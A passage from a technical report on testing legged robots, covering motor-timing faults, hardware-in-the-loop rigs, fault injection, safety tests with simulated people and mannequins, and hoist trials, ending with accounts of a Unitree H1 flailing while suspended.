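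Menlo doesn't publish the faulty settings, but its later ones show how easy the mistake is to make. Menlo gives a representative stiffness of 65 and damping of 5, and an inertia of 0.096 for the rotor and gearbox at the hip. With those values ζ is 1.0, so the joint should settle without overshooting. But the motor also has to swing the leg. If that raises the total inertia to 0.5, ζ falls to 0.44 and the joint is underdamped.

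Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment* describes the fault on the CAN bus. The firmware requested motor readings in sequence, but the replies could arrive in a different order, which CAN allows. Each message was valid, but the policy received a mix of old and new readings that looked like real leg movements. It overcorrected for these movements, which shook the legs.

For example, if a knee is turning at 3 radians per second, a reading that is 5 milliseconds older than usual is wrong by 0.015 radians, or nearly a degree. Menlo's *Simulation Training Environment* lists random errors of up to 0.01 radians in the joint angles during training, so the error from lateness alone would be larger. It also grows with the joint's speed.

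Menlo reports that neither repair worked alone. The policy still reacted to movements that had not happened when only the damping was corrected, and it still overshot when only the readings were put in order. This fits the arithmetic above, since late readings reduce damping and an underdamped joint already has little. But Menlo gives no measurements of the shaking after each repair, so the claim that both were needed rests on its engineers' account.

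After the bus repair, the firmware sampled the motors at the intended rate and waited for replies in the expected order. Menlo also brought the simulation closer to the robot by delaying the simulated readings during training to match the order in which the real robot collects them. The delay was up to 10 milliseconds for the joints read first, up to 5 for the next group, and zero for the ankles. The retrained policy walked forwards, backwards and sideways at 0.6 metres per second on the real legs, and recovered from pushes.

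### What the rig found and what only the robot showed

Menlo's motor emulator tests the same weakness deliberately. The motor's datasheet promises a response in 0.4 milliseconds, but the real response varies, so the emulator delays each one by a random amount between 0.4 and 2 milliseconds. Menlo says this exposed timing assumptions in the firmware and the policy before tests on hardware. It lists four kinds of fault that the rig is meant to catch:

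- race conditions, in which the result depends on whether a motor's reply or the control loop finishes first
- errors in decoding messages when the bus is busy
- policies that can't cope with jitter
- drift in the estimate of which way is down, when the sensor readings and control cycles fall out of step

Menlo doesn't describe a specific bug of any of these kinds, or say how many the rig has caught.

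The delays are too short to disrupt a slow walk directly, since 2 milliseconds adds only 1.4 degrees of phase lag at 2 hertz. They are more useful for changing the order of events. If the firmware sends two requests 0.12 milliseconds apart and the emulator delays each reply independently, the replies will arrive in the wrong order about 43 per cent of the time. The rig should therefore be able to reproduce the fault that shook the legs, although Menlo doesn't say it found the fault there.

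| Fault | Where it appeared, according to Menlo |
|---|---|
| Timing assumptions in the firmware and policy | On the rig, before hardware tests |
| Shaking at start-up from underdamped corrections | On the robot |
| Motor readings out of order | In deployment; Menlo doesn't say whether the rig showed it |
| Drift caused by small asymmetries in the real legs | On the robot |
| Faulty CAN hardware and corrupted data | On the robot |
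| A processor that slowed down as it heated up | On the robot, during long runs |

Menlo reported the last two faults in *How we achieved zero-shot sim2real for Asimov* (2026), published six months after the description of the rig. The CAN hardware built into the robot's processor was unreliable, so Menlo moved to separate CAN chips, and later to a model with larger message buffers. The rig's virtual bus existed only in software, so it could not have shown this problem, but an HIL rig with the real bus might have.

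The board overheated because Menlo had adopted a version of Linux designed to meet timing deadlines more reliably. The hot processor then slowed itself down, and the motors' responses gradually got worse. Menlo fixed the slowdown and added a fan. A bench test that ran the real board in its closed housing for hours could probably have caught this too, but an automated test lasting a few minutes would have missed it.

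### Breaking things on purpose

Menlo's random delays are a mild form of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault and observe how the rest of the system responds. On a rig, they can repeat the same fault at the same moment of the same stride, which is almost impossible on a walking robot.

The emulator drops a packet by withholding a reply, and the software needs to detect the loss quickly. If the bin robot's firmware reads its tilt sensor 200 times a second and raises an alarm only after ten missing replies, detection takes 50 milliseconds. In the single-mass model of the robot, a lean grows by about 18 per cent in that time.

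A frozen sensor is harder to detect than one that stops sending data, because it keeps sending plausible values. If the tilt reading freezes while the robot is upright, it still looks normal. Real readings always vary slightly, so one defence is to reject a value that repeats exactly too many times. Engineers can test on the rig whether this catches a frozen sensor without raising false alarms when the robot stands still.

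Engineers overload the processor by running other demanding programs alongside the control software, and they record the software's longest cycle. The average cycle time can look normal even when one cycle in ten thousand misses its deadline, which at 200 cycles a second is one miss every 50 seconds. Processing a camera image or writing a large log file can also overload the processor in ordinary use.

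Some faults need extra circuitry to reproduce. In its advert, Agility asks for relays that can break a connection or short it to the battery or to ground. The same signals can test safety functions, such as whether the robot stops when a sensor appears to have detected a person.

Engineers need a baseline to compare test results with. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), which altered CAN messages to a real car's control unit, first recorded a fault-free "golden run". The researchers then injected faults, such as a wrongly scaled speed reading, and looked for differences in engine speed, torque and the car's motion.

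In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) report tests of self-driving software running on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer also common in robots, while a workstation simulated the car, the road and the camera images. The car overtook another vehicle successfully in 97 per cent of runs when 1 per cent of the images were missing, but in only 55 per cent when 10 per cent were missing. The success rate for following another vehicle fell much less, from nearly 100 to 94 per cent.

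The cameras sent ten images a second, so a 10 per cent loss is about one image a second. A team that had tested only vehicle following might have considered this harmless. The comparison suggests testing a walking robot by injecting faults during the hardest part of its task, such as lifting a bin while turning, because a robot standing still could pass easily.

Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped individual bits in the computer's calculations. Errors in the control software did the most harm because its commands go straight to the steering and brakes. Errors in the software that interprets images did the least, since the next image can correct them.

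Engineers can inject many faults without any hardware. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) simulates sensor dropouts, wrongly scaled readings, and delayed control in MuJoCo. These tests show how the policy responds to a fault, but not whether the firmware would have detected it or how quickly.

### When the motor is only a model

An emulated motor reproduces only the behavior its programmer knew about. *Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control* (Sakal, Nehma and colleagues, 2025) shows what an emulation can miss. A satellite turns by speeding up and slowing down heavy wheels. The researchers put four real motors on a bench to act as these wheels and simulated the satellite on a computer. The motors' drivers communicated over CAN, as in many robot joints.

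The researchers added the motors gradually. At first, the real motors received the same commands as simulated ones, but the simulated satellite responded only to the simulated motors. This let them compare the two without any risk that a fault would spread. The real motors often didn't move, because they didn't respond to currents below about 300 milliamps and most of the controller's commands were smaller than that. The simulated motors, built from datasheet values, had no such dead zone.

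Adding 300 milliamps to every command made the wheels' speed erratic. The researchers eventually switched from current commands to speed commands, and the real motors then followed the simulated ones closely. A robot joint with a similar dead zone might not respond to the small corrections that keep the robot upright, then lurch when a command exceeded the threshold.

Another fault appeared when the researchers let the real motors affect the simulated satellite. The simulator needed the wheels' acceleration to calculate the satellite's motion, so the researchers derived it from noisy speed readings and smoothed it with a filter. The filter's delay made the system unstable. A real satellite would not have this problem, because its body responds directly to the wheels. The researchers stabilized the simulated satellite by using calculated accelerations instead of measured ones, but it then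 no longer responded to everything the real wheels did.

*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) reports a similar gap in drones. The neural network took only 93.4 microseconds per calculation on the drone's small flight computer, so processor speed was not a problem. The drone's position and speed in real flight largely matched the simulation, but the motor commands differed more. The researchers suspect they misjudged how quickly the motors respond, an error that an emulator using the same value would have reproduced. They recommend measuring the motor and propeller on a test bench.

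The real motors on a test rig don't carry the robot's weight, and they cool in open air instead of inside a leg next to another hot motor. The floor, the bins and the soles of the feet are still simulated, so the rig can't reveal a slippery patch or a bin that bends. It can show that the stop command reached every motor within 10 milliseconds, but testing whether the real robot then falls over requires a trial on a hoist.

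Drone developers can fly the real machine among simulated obstacles, as Sun and colleagues do, so they don't have to model the motors. Walking robots can also be tested among simulated obstacles, but they need a real floor and can still fall.

### What a rig costs, and when teams do without one

The equipment can be cheap. Yuan and Kurdahi put the cost of their rig at under $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car. The time required is a bigger obstacle. They estimate that an engineer needs 12 hours to prepare tests for each type of fault. Each run then takes 12 minutes, including set-up, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours.

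Using a language model to write the tests cut the preparation for each fault type from 12 hours to 10 minutes. For 20 fault types and 1,000 runs, the total fell only from 440 hours to 203, because the runs took as long as before. A rig with a real processor can't run faster than real time, as ordinary simulation can, so a team that wants to finish sooner has to build more rigs.

Skilled staff cost far more than the equipment. Agility advertised a salary of $190,000 to $247,000 for one engineer to lead the software side of its test racks. Menlo spent less than $30,000 on research and development for its first legs, according to its *How we built humanoid legs from the ground up in 100 days*. An elaborate rig could cost a small team more than a robot that cheap, which may be one reason Menlo built its rig almost entirely in software.

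Many teams do not report a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) stage. Chen and colleagues took their humanoid policy from two simulators straight to the robot. *ZEST* (2026), which trains robots in athletic skills, describes a similar route from training to a simulator that mirrors the robot's software, and then to the robot. Sun and colleagues compared thirteen simulators and platforms for drones, including their own, and listed HIL testing for six.

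Research teams that buy a finished robot have a reasonable case for skipping hardware-in-the-loop testing, because the manufacturer has presumably already debugged the bus and the motor boards. Closed firmware may also leave them no choice. Menlo, which had earlier worked with a Unitree G1, complained that the robot's closed firmware hid the main causes of failure. Such teams can still measure delays on the real robot and reproduce them in training. *SLIM* (2025) did this for a four-legged robot with an arm, varying the delay in motor readings between 3 and 13 milliseconds. A firm that designs its own electronics has a much weaker case for skipping the stage, since nobody else has tested them.

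A missing HIL stage matters most when a result depends on timing. *Aero-VPA* (2026) presents a drone controller for small onboard computers, but the evaluation ran its software on a cloud graphics processor connected to a simulated flight controller. The design includes a proof that the drone can stop before it hits an obstacle if it starts braking within 0.53 seconds. In simulation, the drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command and then followed it with a lag of another 0.5 seconds, so the guarantee does not hold for the tested system, according to the paper.

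Some firms have instead replaced a hardware rig with software. Chef Robotics' *Testing Conveyor Logic Without Hardware* (2026) describes robots that put ingredients into trays on a conveyor. An industrial computer stops the conveyor and restarts it once every robot has finished. Engineers used to test this with a manual HIL procedure, and some timing bugs appeared only on a customer's production line. Chef wrote an emulator of the conveyor's controller, and engineers can now reproduce those bugs on a laptop. This works partly because the control loop runs only once every 50 milliseconds, so a delay of a millisecond or two on the laptop makes little difference. In a test of a leg joint, the same delay could hide a real fault or create a false one.

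*EmbedGym* (2026) uses processor emulators to run the exact program that engineers would load onto a physical board, with simulated sensors that return the same bytes as real ones. This can catch a wrong sensor setting or a badly formed message before the board exists. But such emulators don't usually reproduce a processor's exact timing, so a team that needs its control loop to always finish within 5 milliseconds still has to test it on the real board.

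## How can a robot's response to people be tested with nobody in reach?

A robot that shares a floor with people has to notice them and then stop or move out of their way. Nobody should have to step in front of an untested robot to test this. Engineers can instead test the real safety computer with simulated people, run the real robot among simulated obstacles, or put a dummy in the robot's path.

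### From sensing a person to standing still

A robot responds to a person in four steps. Sensors on the robot or in the building pick up the person, and software recognises that someone is there. The software then decides what the robot should do. It sends a command, often across a network and through other computers. Finally, the robot stops or moves away.

The robot keeps moving while it detects a person and responds. If the bin robot walks at 1 metre per second and takes 0.2 seconds to detect someone, 0.05 to decide and 0.05 to pass on the command, it covers 0.3 metres before it begins to stop. A failure at a single step, from detection to braking, can be enough to cause an injury, because good brakes don't help if the cameras miss the person.

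| Test | Sense | Decide | Send | Stop or move away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real safety computer, digital people | Real detection software, simulated camera images | Real | Real network, simulated machine at the far end | Not tested |
| Real robot, virtual obstacles | Simulated sensor readings | Real | Real | Real |
| Real robot, dummy | Real sensors, artificial person | Real | Real | Real |

### Digital people and a real safety computer

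NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, a software package for developers, monitors a work site through cameras mounted on the building. Its main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers at a dock. According to NVIDIA, a forklift's own safety sensors can register the trailer walls and cargo as obstacles, which makes the forklift crawl or stop. When the overhead cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard protection. If the system fails to detect a person then, the error is especially dangerous because the forklift's own sensors won't make it stop.

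NVIDIA's *Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing* describes how to test this system with two computers. A workstation simulates the dock, the forklift and several digital people. An IGX Thor, the industrial computer that a real installation would use, runs the production detection and safety software. When a digital person walks into the loading area, the test goes like this:

1. The workstation renders what three overhead cameras would show and streams the video across a real network.
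2. Detection software on the IGX Thor finds the person, tracks them and reports that someone has entered the area.
3. A second program combines the reports from the different cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
4. The decision program withdraws the forklift's permission to work with its protection muted, and sends this decision in a 64-byte message.
5. The workstation acknowledges the message and translates it into the protocols that industrial controllers use. A light in the simulated scene changes colour.

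Engineers can run the same software on one machine as a software-in-the-loop (SIL) test. NVIDIA's *SIL Overview* estimates that a team can try more than 100 scenarios a day in simulation, compared with 5 to 10 using physical equipment. The simulated scenarios can include a person walking in while the forklift is at full speed, or several people entering at once. Moving the software to the IGX Thor adds the real processor, its memory limits and real network delays.

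Some faults depend on when the software starts. NVIDIA's *Deploy the HIL Closed Loop* warns that if engineers start the safety software while the forklift is already in the trailer, the software can get stuck in a state where it never permits muting again. This errs on the safe side, but at a real dock the forklift might drive slowly through every trailer until someone restarted the software.

An alarm also has to turn on and off at the right time. NVIDIA offers a tool that scores this by comparing the alarm with the simulator's record of where every digital person is. The tool works with the single-computer SIL test. For the two-computer test, engineers following the deployment guide read the logs and check that the decisions follow the forklift's movements. That check could miss an alarm that was always half a second late.

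The main limit is that the result, in NVIDIA's words, "validates the decision path, not a vehicle's response to it". The simulated forklift drives around a fixed loop and ignores every safety message. Even in a real installation, the system only raises an alarm or signals that the area is clear, and the company that installs it has to make the forklift act on the signal.

A correct decision within 0.2 seconds may not prevent a collision if a loaded forklift needs three metres to stop on a wet floor. The network can also fail. In NVIDIA's *HIL Architecture*, the decision program sends a "heartbeat" message every five seconds to show that the link still works, and logs a warning if a message goes unacknowledged for more than three seconds. A forklift moving at 1 metre per second travels five metres between heartbeats. Its own controller determines whether it would stop when the messages ceased,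 and the test doesn't include that controller.

The gap would matter even more for the bin robot, which can't stop just by braking the way a forklift can. A test that ended with the stop command wouldn't show whether the robot stayed upright or how far it walked before stopping.

The simulated images also leave out real problems such as dirty lenses and failed lamps. Halos includes a monitor that detects blocked cameras and unfamiliar lighting, then restores the forklift's own protection. According to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*, the two-computer test doesn't include this monitor by default. The test also runs the decision program on the IGX Thor's ordinary processor cores unless engineers set up the chip's separate safety processor. A team that plans to use either feature in production therefore has to change the standard test to cover it.

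NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the version that introduced this test as early access, with some features unfit for production. The guides show how to run the test and what it can cover, but they give no detection rates or response times, so they don't show how well the safety system performs.

Simulated people also do only what they are programmed to do, so tests with them can miss less obvious dangers. One way to find these dangers is to program the simulated people as adversaries that seek out hazardous situations, as in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021).

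### A real robot among virtual obstacles

Engineers need the real robot to test how it stops. They can run it in an empty room while a simulator supplies the readings its sensors would give if the room were occupied. The test then involves the robot's real weight, motors and brakes, but if the robot fails to avoid a simulated obstacle, it hits nothing.

Sun and colleagues test a drone's response to people with nobody in reach by giving it simulated camera images as it flies. Motion-capture cameras track the drone's position and tilt, and a computer puts a virtual drone at the matching point in a simulated scene. The simulator renders what the drone's camera would see there 30 times a second, so the images change as the drone moves. The policy uses these images and the drone's measured motion to choose the thrust and rotation, and a radio link carries the commands to the real drone.

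The researchers used this set-up to test a policy that races through gates while avoiding randomly placed obstacles. They report that it performs nearly equally well in simulation and on real drones. But its 100 per cent success rate on three tracks comes from simulation, and they give no success rate for the flights among virtual obstacles. In the similar drone-racing study described earlier, laps were slower in fully real flight.

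The drone that Sun and colleagues flew among virtual obstacles also differed from the one they used for fully real flights. It weighed 470 grams without its battery, while the other weighed 750. Its policy ran on a ground computer so that crashes wouldn't damage expensive hardware, but this raised the communication delay from under 30 milliseconds to about 90. At 10 metres per second, a drone travels 0.3 metres in 30 milliseconds and 0.9 metres in 90. The researchers allowed for the delay in training, but a near miss in this set-up is not directly equivalent to a near miss for the heavier drone.

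The same method works on wheeled robots, and has been used with virtual people. Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2025), in *SimPRIVE*, drove a small rover around an empty room of 5 by 3 metres while its software received images and laser readings from a virtual corridor containing furniture and stationary pedestrians. A policy steered the rover using the simulated laser readings, and a separate program cut the rover's top speed from 1 to 0.5 metres per second whenever it detected a pedestrian in the simulated images.

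The rover could still hit the real walls, so a simple program monitored the real laser scanner's readings and stopped the rover when anything came within 1.5 metres. The researchers had found that this distance reliably prevented collisions at full speed. The simulation then paused, the rover turned towards open space, and the virtual journey continued from where it had stopped. These pauses let the rover cover a long virtual corridor in a small room.

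Engineers can add virtual people to the input of the bin robot's policy and leave its safety controller connected to the real sensors. This keeps the people running the test safe, because a safety controller that received only simulated readings wouldn't stop the robot for a technician who walked into the room. To test the safety controller's own response to virtual people, engineers need a locked door and an independent way to stop the robot.

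Rendering the scene and sending the data back took 72 milliseconds on average over 10,000 cycles, but more than 200 milliseconds in 15 of them. Nesti and colleagues note that the usual delay is comparable to the time a real 3D laser scanner takes per scan. They consider the rare long delays harmless because they affect only the virtual world. This is reasonable for checking that the rover can find its way, but less so for measuring how quickly it reacts to a person. At 1 metre per second, a 200-millisecond delay adds 20 centimetres to the distance travelled, and engineers might attribute that delay to the robot instead of the test equipment.

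Other researchers have tested how wheeled robots avoid virtual objects. Drudi, Pichierri and colleagues (2026), in *VirTooS*, had a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, drive to a series of points in their laboratory while avoiding virtual obstacles. They also combined one real Jackal with several virtual ones, which lets a team with only one robot test how that robot would behave in a fleet. In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025), a scaled-down car stopped for a virtual car and for a pedestrian crossing the road, though the size of the laboratory limited how complex the traffic could be.

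For manufacturing robots, the nearest equivalent is a protective system that could also serve as a test. *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation* (Hoang, Chan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that put an invisible barrier around a worker, which moved with them, and let workers place other barriers around objects. The robot planned a new path whenever a barrier blocked its old one. Engineers could move such a barrier through an empty work cell to check that the robot avoids it. The software would be given the barrier's position, so this would not test whether the robot can detect a person.

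Legged robots are harder to test this way. Nesti and colleagues note that they depend heavily on the forces between their feet and the ground, and suggest starting on flat floors. Pauses would also be a problem, because a humanoid that stops in mid-stride can't simply turn and return to its previous speed as a rover can. It has to start walking again, and may reach the virtual person on the other foot. The bin robot would probably need a room large enough to complete the test without pausing, and the room would also need space for a fall. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a study of humanoids on rough terrain, recommends keeping bystanders out of the robot's operating area and the area where it could fall.

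### Dummies and test targets

A simulator can't show whether the robot's real cameras will detect someone in a dark jacket against a dark shelf. To test this, engineers put a plain cylinder or a clothed mannequin in the robot's path, or move a mannequin across it on a motorised platform.

The rules for driverless industrial trucks include this kind of test. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the standard, has one clause on detecting people in a truck's path and another on testing that detection. Its scope includes autonomous mobile robots. According to the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021), the standard's requirements for each zone, including those on truck speed, depend partly on whether the truck's person detection is active.

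In the simplest test, the robot approaches a stationary target at a fixed speed. Engineers record its distance from the target when it first detects it, when it begins to stop and when it comes to rest. The gap left at the end is

clearance = detection distance − speed × delay − stopping distance

If the bin robot is moving at 1 metre per second when it detects a dummy 3 metres away, begins to stop 0.3 seconds later and then travels another 0.8 metres, it stops 1.9 metres from the dummy. A person walking towards the robot would close some of that gap, and the separation-distance formula for industrial robots accounts for this.

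The separate measurements are more useful than the clearance alone. A robot that detects the dummy late may need a better camera, while one that detects it early but stops late may need a different gait. Engineers can repeat the run with the dummy half hidden behind a shelf, with sunlight coming through the dock door, or with the robot carrying a bin, which adds weight and may block its view of anything low and close. The shortest clearance matters more than the average, because an average can hide the one run in which the robot almost touched the dummy.

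The object standing in for a person has to suit the robot's sensor. A laser scanner measures distance and can trigger a stop for anything in its path, so a cylinder as thick as a lower leg is a fair test. A neural network that looks for people in camera images may correctly ignore a cylinder. A mannequin may be easier or harder for it to recognise than a worker, and a heat-sensing camera may miss an unheated mannequin. If the mannequin rides on a platform, the robot may be stopping for the platform. One way to check is to send the platform across empty.

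People also take postures that a standing dummy does not. A worker who crouches to pick up a label may be hidden behind the bin the robot is carrying. Someone who leans over to grab a bin can put an arm within the robot's reach while their feet are still outside the area a floor-level scanner covers. Engineers can build a crouching dummy or one with an outstretched arm, but they have to think of the posture first.

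A robot's response to a surprise depends partly on when the surprise comes. Engineers can release a moving mannequin just after the bin robot lifts a foot, then repeat the run with the release a tenth of a second later. A volunteer couldn't time this as precisely, and nobody gets hurt if the robot doesn't stop. But the mannequin keeps moving along its track whatever the robot does, so the test leaves out how the robot would respond to a person who stops, steps back or tries to get past.

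### Putting the tests together

For the bin robot, engineers could first test the real safety computer with digital people. Suppose the computer sends the stop command 0.2 seconds after a digital person steps out from behind a shelf. The engineers then show the same scene to the real robot as it walks through an empty room at 1 metre per second, and find that it travels another 0.8 metres after the command before stopping. At that speed, the robot would cover 0.2 metres before the command, so its predicted total stopping distance is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 metre.

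Next, they roll a mannequin out from behind a real shelf. If the robot travels 1.3 metres before it stops, something in the real set-up has added 0.3 metres. If the stop command went out after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, the delay is probably in the real cameras or in how well the software recognises the mannequin. If the command went out on time, the engineers should check the robot's feet, the floor and the weight of the bin. If they had run only the mannequin test, they would know the total stopping distance but have nothing to compare it with.

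Engineers can also test the robot's response to a real person who is somewhere else. A simulator copies the person's movements, and the robot responds to the copy. Nesti and colleagues cite a study that joined a vehicle and a pedestrian in this way, using a room that displays a virtual world. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) also couples test environments to study how vehicles and cyclists respond to each other. For the bin robot, this could show what happens when it and a person both move to the same side. However, the person might be bolder than usual because they would know that the robot couldn't touch them.

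Some researchers have tested a humanoid's response with a person in reach. In *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), someone suddenly approached a Unitree G1 from behind, and the robot avoided them. The test combined real sensors, a real robot body and a real person, but the person knew what was about to happen. A worker who turns round to find the bin robot a metre away may be startled and freeze, jump back into a shelf or try to push it away.

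Workers' behaviour also changes with experience. After a few weeks, someone who has seen the robot stop every time may start cutting in front of it to save a few steps. Others may find its constant stops so annoying that they block a sensor or force it out of the way with a pallet truck. Engineers can reproduce these habits with a dummy, but only after watching people work near the robot.

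## What do trials on a tether and behind a barrier show?

Before the bin robot can walk towards a mannequin, it has to stand and walk without falling over. Engineers usually test this first on a hoist, whose line catches the robot if it loses its balance. Later they remove the line and run the robot behind a barrier, ideally long enough to find faults that a ten-minute trial would miss.

Full-size humanoids are hard to test without a tether or barrier. According to *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024), they have often weighed more than a person of the same size, so handling one takes at least two or three people and a gantry. Motors that produce about 300 newton-metres can also severely injure people nearby. The researchers instead built a 16-kilogram robot that one person can operate indoors. However, a robot that small would struggle to carry warehouse bins.

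### A hoist trial, step by step

Robot makers publish start-up instructions that can serve as a plan for a first trial. AgiBot's *Custom Motion Control Development and Deployment Guide* is for developers who replace the controller of a Chinese-made humanoid with a learned one. AgiBot's *Startup Guide* and Unitree's *G1 User Manual* cover ordinary use. For the bin robot, a trial based on these instructions might go like this:

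1. Engineers tie the line to both shoulders, raise the robot until its feet hang clear of the floor, and check the emergency stop. They turn on the power and wait about a minute, until the joints are limp.
2. They give every joint a low stiffness, so that a person can move it against slight resistance. They move the joints one at a time and check that each reading changes in the right direction.
3. They raise the stiffness and hold the joints at the angles of a normal standing posture. The policy isn't running yet.
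4. They lower the robot slowly. The feet take more of the weight and the line takes less, until both soles are flat on the floor and the line hangs slack.
5. They start the policy while one person holds the emergency stop.
6. They push the robot lightly. If it keeps its balance, they let it step on the spot, and then walk and turn with the line still slack.
7. To finish, they return the joints to fixed angles, lift the robot and only then turn off the motors.

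Engineers have already done a similar joint check in simulation, but the physical check can find different faults, such as two motor cables plugged into the wrong sockets. While the robot is suspended, this mistake moves the wrong joint a few degrees, but it could make the robot fall if it were standing on the floor.

Testing parts of the robot separately also makes faults easier to find. The researchers who built *SLIM*, the four-legged robot with an arm, first ran one policy on the arm alone, fixed to a table, and another on the legs without the arm, to avoid a catastrophic failure the first time the whole robot moved.

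With a robot on a hoist, engineers can push it harder as the trial goes on and stop when it begins to struggle. They can work up to a push like the one in *HAFO* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where a simulated Unitree G1 quickly recovered its balance after a force of 250 newtons was applied for 0.2 seconds. With nothing resisting it, that push would change the speed of a 35-kilogram robot by 250 × 0.2 / 35 ≈ 1.4 metres per second, about the speed of a brisk walk.

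Several makers require the robot's feet to be on the floor before a balancing policy starts. Fourier, another Chinese humanoid maker, tells users to wait until the robot "is standing firmly on the ground". Unitree's instructions for a four-legged robot allow low-level commands but not high-level ones while it hangs. Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021) warns against lifting the robot in "sport mode" because it may act unpredictably and hurt someone.

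A hoist also lets engineers test the emergency stop safely. Unitree's *Guidelines for Installation and Use of Protective Brackets/Ropes* tells owners not to use the stop switch unless a rope and frame protect the robot, because otherwise the robot would suffer serious damage that the warranty doesn't cover. An owner who follows this advice can't freely use the emergency stop once the rope comes off, so the robot needs a controlled stop by then.

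### How hard the line pulls

A slack line lets the robot pick up speed before it catches. Suppose a robot of mass m falls straight down through the slack h, then stretches the line by d before it stops. Gravity does work mg(h + d) over the whole drop, and the line has to absorb all of it over the distance d. If the line's average force is F, then Fd = mg(h + d), so

F = mg(1 + h/d)

For a 70-kilogram robot that falls through 0.10 metres of slack and then stretches the line by 0.05 metres, the average force is F = 70 × 9.8 × (1 + 0.10/0.05) ≈ 2,060 newtons, three times the robot's weight. If the line behaves like a spring, its pull rises from zero to a peak of twice the average, about 4,120 newtons. A hoist that can only just lift the robot may therefore fail when it has to stop the robot's fall.

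| Slack | Stretch | Average force | Peak force, if the line acts as a spring | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 1,370 N | 2,740 N | 0.10 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 2,060 N | 4,120 N | 0.15 m |
| 0.30 m | 0.05 m | 4,800 N | 9,600 N | 0.35 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 1,030 N | 2,060 N | 0.30 m |

These figures show the effect of each distance separately, but a real line stretches further when the robot falls further, so extra slack raises the force by less than the table shows. A stretchier line puts less force on the robot's shoulders, but if the robot drops 0.30 metres, its knees may hit the floor before the line stops it.

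The formula also assumes that the legs give no support. A robot that tips over usually keeps some weight on its feet, which reduces the downward force. But it swings sideways when the line catches it, and the sideways pull at the top of the frame can tip the frame over, so the frame needs a wide or bolted base.

### How the line changes the result

Even a slack line limits what a trial can show. If the hook is 1 metre above the bin robot's shoulders and the line has 0.10 metres of slack, the line goes taut once the robot walks 0.46 metres from under the hook. For longer walks, the hook has to follow the robot along an overhead rail. If the shoulders are 1.4 metres above the ankles, the line also goes taut when the robot stands under the hook and leans by about 14 degrees, so the trial can't show whether the policy would have recovered from a larger lean by itself.

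A taut line carries some of the robot's weight and helps to keep it upright. Suppose a spring device keeps a constant pull T on the line. When the robot leans by a small angle θ, the line pulls its shoulders up and back towards the hook, while gravity pulls the body over:

righting torque ≈ TH(1 + H/L)θ

toppling torque ≈ mgzθ

Here H is the height of the shoulders above the ankles, L is the distance from the shoulders to the hook, and z is the height of the centre of mass above the ankles. With H = 1.4, L = 1 and z = 0.9 metres, a line that carries a tenth of the robot's weight cancels 37 per cent of the toppling torque. If the line carried 27 per cent of the weight, the robot would stay upright without balancing.

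Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, showed that a policy can come to depend on a tether's support. They took a walking policy trained in simulation and trained it further on a real humanoid, 0.56 metres tall and weighing 3.4 kilograms. The humanoid walked on a treadmill while elastic ropes connected its shoulders to a robot arm above it. When the arm stayed at its higher position throughout training, the policy's score rose very quickly because the robot was relying on the ropes for support. The score collapsed in a test with the arm only 2 centimetres lower.

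Hu and colleagues also tried keeping the arm still horizontally, like a fixed gantry. The arm then often dragged the robot back, which made the policy learn less well. They got the best results by letting the arm follow the robot and lowering it gradually. In a final walking test, the policy trained this way put a vertical force of about 1 newton on the arm, roughly 3 per cent of the robot's weight, compared with 2.4 newtons, or about 7 per cent, for the policy trained with the higher arm.

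They could make this comparison because the arm had a force sensor. Without one, it can be hard to tell whether a robot is balancing or leaning on its tether. In *Learning Slope-Adaptive Whole-Body Locomotion for Humanoid Robots in Roofing Construction* (2026), a G1 on a sloping foam mat bent down, held a hammer and positioned a nail gun, with five trials of each motion. The robot stayed attached to a hoist throughout. The researchers didn't measure the hoist's force or report how often it caught the robot, and they note that it may have restricted deep bending. They therefore treat the trials as preliminary evidence that the robot can reproduce the motions, not as an estimate of how often it would fall unaided.

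A tether can also make a robot perform worse. In timed tests of NASA's Valkyrie humanoid, 19 of 33 runs succeeded, 10 ended in falls, and 4 left the robot in a position from which it couldn't keep walking. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) lists the dragging of the safety hoist among the reasons the walking controller sometimes failed to shift weight to the next foot and paused indefinitely.

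Some rigs restrict the robot on purpose. *Analysis of Harpy's Constrained Trotting and Jumping Maneuver* (2025) describes a 300-gram carbon-fibre gantry that stops a legged robot with thrusters from moving sideways, rolling or turning. This lets the researchers study forward motion on its own, but the trials can't show whether the robot would have fallen sideways without the gantry.

### Robots that thrashed on the hoist

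Two videos from 2025 show why people should stay out of reach of a robot on a hoist. Both show a Unitree H1, a 47-kilogram humanoid about 1.8 metres tall.

The first spread online in early May. According to heise's *Malfunction*, the robot was hanging from a frame in an unidentified Chinese factory when its arms began to flail. Two engineers dodged the blows, and nobody was injured.

Accounts differ on what stopped the robot. According to heise, one engineer repositioned the suspension device and switched the robot off. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, writes that a worker regained control by adjusting the support. Boing Boing's *Humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025) adds that the robot stopped moving once it was hanging in the air. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) states that only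 a complete power shutdown worked.

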